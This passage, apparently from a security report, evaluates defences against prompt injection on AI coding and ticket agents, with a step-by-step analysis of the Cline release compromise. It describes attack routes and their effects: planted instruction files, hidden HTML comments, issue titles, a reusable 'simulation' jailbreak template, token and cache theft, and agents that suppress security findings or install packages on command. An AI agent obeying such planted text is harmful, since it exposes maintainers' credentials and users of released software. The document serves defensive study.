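Deleting `.md` files stopped all six attacks that used CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, but it also removes the maintainers' own rules for the agent and any documentation in that format. Anthropic's action now takes the less drastic step of replacing the outsider's copy of certain files with the maintainers' version.

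Both methods depend on a complete list of the files an agent trusts. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these as attack routes, but a filter for `.md` files would miss them. Vendors decide which files an agent trusts, and they added new kinds during the study.

The billing attack has no precise remedy. Maintainers can't lower GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters for a description, so they would have to add their own size check before the model runs. That check would also reject large legitimate pull requests.

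Other filters work on the text itself. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks offline, stripping HTML comments stopped every injected instruction from being followed, but it leaves visible instructions in place. Detectors are designed to recognise injected instructions by their content. Maloyan and Namiot present results for six detectors, from tests by Nasr and colleagues. In earlier reports, fewer than 12% of attacks got past these detectors. When attackers used automatic searches to adapt their text to the detector, keeping whatever worked, 78% to 93% got through.

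An attacker on GitHub can prepare in much the same way, because anyone can copy a public project's workflow file and practise on it.

From this and other published work, Maloyan and Namiot conclude that most defences stop fewer than half of the attacks by a capable attacker who adapts. They call for changes to the design of agents instead of more filters. They were careless with some of their numbers. They write at one point that adaptive attacks beat all 12 defences more than 90% of the time, which their own table contradicts, and they give the number of defences they examined as both 18 and 12. Their general conclusion doesn't depend on which figures are right.

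### Choosing a model that resists

Model makers report much lower attack success rates than they did a year ago, at least for some tasks. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February 2026, without extra safeguards. Anthropic lists coding among its tests against adaptive attackers, who change their text in response to the model's behaviour. If the attempts were independent, 200 failed attacks would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 1.9%, by the formula given earlier for repeated runs.

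The same model did much worse when it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time, and safeguards lowered this only to 57.1%. A good result on coding therefore doesn't show that an agent will resist attacks when it also uses a graphical interface.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. The comparison uses a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the public competition described earlier. The benchmark isn't limited to coding.

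| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, these rates would rise to about 3.0% and 7.2% over 15 attempts. The measured rates over 15 attempts are lower, which suggests that some targets are easier than others and that repeated attempts on a hard one mostly fail.

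Anthropic selected and published this comparison, in which its own models do best. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

The competition, in which attackers could adapt their texts, provides more independent evidence, although the model makers helped to design it. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models, so attacks on a finished product might succeed less often than the 0.5% to 8.5% measured in the competition.

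They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on a weak model, Qwen3 VL, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the most resistant model may therefore work on many projects, whichever model each one uses. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes.

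More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak and not statistically significant. A model's family and training seemed to matter more.

Results from fixed sets of attacks can also be misleading. Maloyan and Namiot cite SecAlign, a training method that reduced attack success from 96% to 2%. In the competition, attacks on several models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, began to succeed more often after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found what worked and reused it.

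Maintainers can't retrain a vendor's model, but they can add a warning to its instructions, as Flutter's maintainers did when they told Gemini to treat the files it reads as untrusted. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this defence. In the experiment, one developer's agent runs tests against a service that another developer controls, and the service returns error messages containing harmful instructions. The researchers tried ten attacks, 15 times each, and paired every attack with a legitimate request for a similar action.

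| Added to the agent's instructions | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about unsafe output | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning about unsafe output | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning made almost no difference to Claude. It may have helped GPT-5.4-mini somewhat, since the same ten attacks succeeded 84.7% of the time in a separate experiment without the warning. The list of forbidden actions stopped most attacks, but GPT-5.4-mini completed only about one in five legitimate requests when given the list. Reading a credential or changing a file's permissions can be right or wrong depending on who asked, which a list of actions doesn't capture.

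These figures apply to error messages and may not carry over to issues. Fu and colleagues found that the same text succeeded 97.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it came back as the result of the agent's own action, but 2.2% of the time when they placed it in an ordinary file. A warning might work better against text in a file or an issue, but there would also be fewer successful attacks to prevent.

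### Limiting what the agent can reach

The measure in the GitInject table that takes the least effort is a single setting, `persist-credentials: false`, which keeps GitHub's copying component from leaving the job's token in the project's folder. It stopped three of the four attempted thefts. The fourth targeted Google's API key, which isn't in that folder.

Isbarov and colleagues advise every project that uses the component to apply the setting, whether or not the project uses an AI agent. The setting didn't interfere with any of the five honest tasks in their tests, but all five were reviews. A workflow that uses the stored token to push changes back to the project would need to supply the token another way.

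Restricting tools stopped all four thefts, because the agent could no longer run the commands that read the credentials. Allowing only a few tools isn't enough by itself, because the attack on Google's example needed only the harmless-looking commands that the example allowed. An agent that can still edit files could also write a harmful command into a program for someone to run later, as Cursor did in most of the AIShellJack attacks that tried this.

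Neither measure stopped any of the four attacks that suppress a finding. These attacks only require the agent to read the code, decide what matters and write a comment, which it must also do in an honest review. They succeed when the comment omits a warning it should have included, so there is no forbidden command to block or stolen data to intercept.

Filtering by file path doesn't solve this either. If a workflow skips reviews of pull requests that change only CLAUDE.md, an attacker can change the program's code as well. Running the review without the outsider's instruction file is more promising, since Claude reported the flaw when the researchers did this as a control. It wouldn't stop the version of the attack that puts its instruction in the pull request's description, which still suppressed the finding under the recommended combination.

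### Separating reading from acting

Some designs try to prevent a model from doing harm even if planted text fools it. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request without seeing any outside text. The other reads the outside text but can't use tools, and ordinary software controls where its answers go. A planted instruction can therefore change the second model's answers but can't add a step to the plan.

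Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of AgentDojo tasks. The result is strong, but AgentDojo is one of the simulators that missed most of the attacks that worked on real runners.

A pipeline can separate the two roles by running them as ordinary, separate jobs. OpenAI's October 2025 example for Codex did this, but a later version loosened the separation. With separate jobs, an injected instruction could change the review's wording but couldn't use a token with write access.

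Restricting the kinds of output an agent can produce doesn't control what it puts in them. In the GitLost attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent included a private file in a comment it was allowed to post. In an automatic review, the harmful output is the verdict, so a design that passes on the reader's answer will also pass on a false "no problems found".

Under Meta's "Rule of Two", a simpler guide, an agent should have no more than two of untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because it includes changes as well as leaks. But a review agent with no access to sensitive data follows the rule and can still approve a flawed module.

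### Narrower access for ticket assistants

Firms that attacked ticket assistants have recommended similar controls, mostly without measuring how much each one helps. Supervised execution has the clearest support, because AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow's agents worked only without it. But it depends on a person reading each request carefully, which takes much of the time the automation was supposed to save.

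Putting harmless and powerful agents in separate teams only limits the damage. A stricter defence would give an agent the same access rights as whoever wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's access rules would then have blocked the request for someone else's ticket, but a support engineer's assistant would also lose access to the internal documents that make it useful.

A setting may also protect less than its name suggests, as the attacks on Rovo and Cursor showed. Before relying on one, a company should try to bypass it using harmless data.

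### Checking the result

If an agent can advise but not merge, a person has to decide whether to merge. All nine attacks still succeeded in this set-up, because the researchers counted a leaked token or a misleading review as a success even if nobody merged anything. This restriction blocks an automatic route to the third of the four steps to a release and leaves the rest to the reviewer.

Isbarov and colleagues advise projects that accept outside contributions to have a person review whatever the agent approves. They didn't test whether reviewers would notice the planted flaw. In their example, the reviewer would have to recognise the unsafe comparison and distrust both the comment beside it and the agent's favourable review.

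The competition provides some indirect evidence about what people could notice, because it usually required the agent's final answer to conceal the attack. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out a harmful action, it met this requirement and the scenario's other conditions only 23.7% of the time, so its answer often contained a clue. The logs of an agent's actions contain more clues, but Dziemian and colleagues consider the logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

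Text that is still online is weaker evidence. Only one target in the GitHub census had removed an attack. Maintainers of the others may not have seen the hidden text, or may have seen no reason to delete it.

People also get tired of being asked for approval. To limit this, Maloyan and Namiot propose four levels of control. An agent could read files inside the project without notifying the user, and its edits would appear in an activity log. Shell commands, network requests and access to other projects would need approval, and the agent could never read credentials. Maloyan and Namiot don't measure whether developers would read the remaining approval requests more carefully.

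A second agent could check the first. Maloyan and Namiot cite a study in which this stopped every attack, across 55 attack types. But an attacker may be able to mislead the checking agent too, as Novee did with the second of OpenAI's two Codex agents.

### Common advice compared with the evidence

Maloyan and Namiot note that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. This ranking helps a company decide which risks to prioritise, but not which controls to buy. The evidence for more specific advice varies widely.

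| Advice | Given by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent few tools and permissions | Anthropic, Google | Tested live: stops theft by command, but not suppressed findings |
| Limit who can start the agent | Vendors' defaults, Isbarov and colleagues | Tested live: stops outsiders' attacks by refusing them service |
| Remove hidden text | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tested offline: works for HTML comments, not for visible text |
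| Tell the model to distrust what it reads | Flutter's prompt file | Tested on error messages: little effect |
| Read outsiders' raw text before the agent does | Anthropic | A precaution with no measured success rate |
| Approve risky actions by hand | Maloyan and Namiot | Argued, not measured |
| Sign the descriptions of an agent's tools | Maloyan and Namiot | Shows who published a tool, but not whether an agent will misuse it |

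Reading the raw text of an issue would expose an HTML comment, but it would not have stopped adnanthekhan's attack on Copilot, which relied on a later edit to the issue.

### Where the Cline chain would have broken

Cline's February 2026 release is a useful test of these measures because the attack passed through many parts of the pipeline. An issue title led Claude to install a package, the package poisoned a shared cache, and the nightly workflow then exposed a token for publishing on npm. The next table applies each control separately, assuming this reconstruction is correct.

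| Control | Effect on the chain | Cost to Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent | Breaks it before Claude reads the title | Strangers' issues wait for a person |
| Strip hidden text and outsiders' instruction files | None: the title was visible | Little |
| Don't store the checkout credential | None: the attack didn't need that token | None for triage |
| No shell for the triage agent | Breaks it when Claude tries to install the package | Claude can't run commands to investigate a bug |
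| Read issues in one job, post replies from another | None if the first job keeps its shell and the shared cache | An extra job |
| A person reviews every pull request | None: there was no pull request | Reviewers' time |
| No shared cache in workflows that publish | Breaks it between the runner and the token | Slower nightly builds |
| Nightly tokens that can't publish final releases | Limits the damage to test versions | A separate package and publisher |
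| npm accepts releases only from Cline's workflows | Makes the stolen token useless | No publishing by hand |
| Test that an old token no longer works | Stops the release of 17 February | A few minutes |

Of the three measures in the recommended GitInject combination, only the restriction on tools would have helped. The setting that had no drawbacks in those tests protects against theft of the token in the project's folder. It would have made no difference here, because the attacker used the runner's access to the cache and didn't need that token.

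Choosing a resistant model wouldn't have been enough either. The triage workflow ran Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, at 0.5%. Yet in all of Khan's tests, it followed the instruction in his planted title to install a helper program, which can look like a normal part of investigating a bug. The 0.5% is an average over many people's attempts, so a model with that rate can still be vulnerable to one well-chosen request that works consistently.

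The last four controls don't depend on the model, so they would also have helped against an attacker who reached the runner through script injection. The npm rule deserves the most attention because Cline already used trusted publishing and only had to close the older route. The rule would have stopped the release that took place, but code running inside the nightly workflow might still have published a harmful version through the approved route. To prevent that, Cline would also have needed to keep the shared cache out of that workflow.
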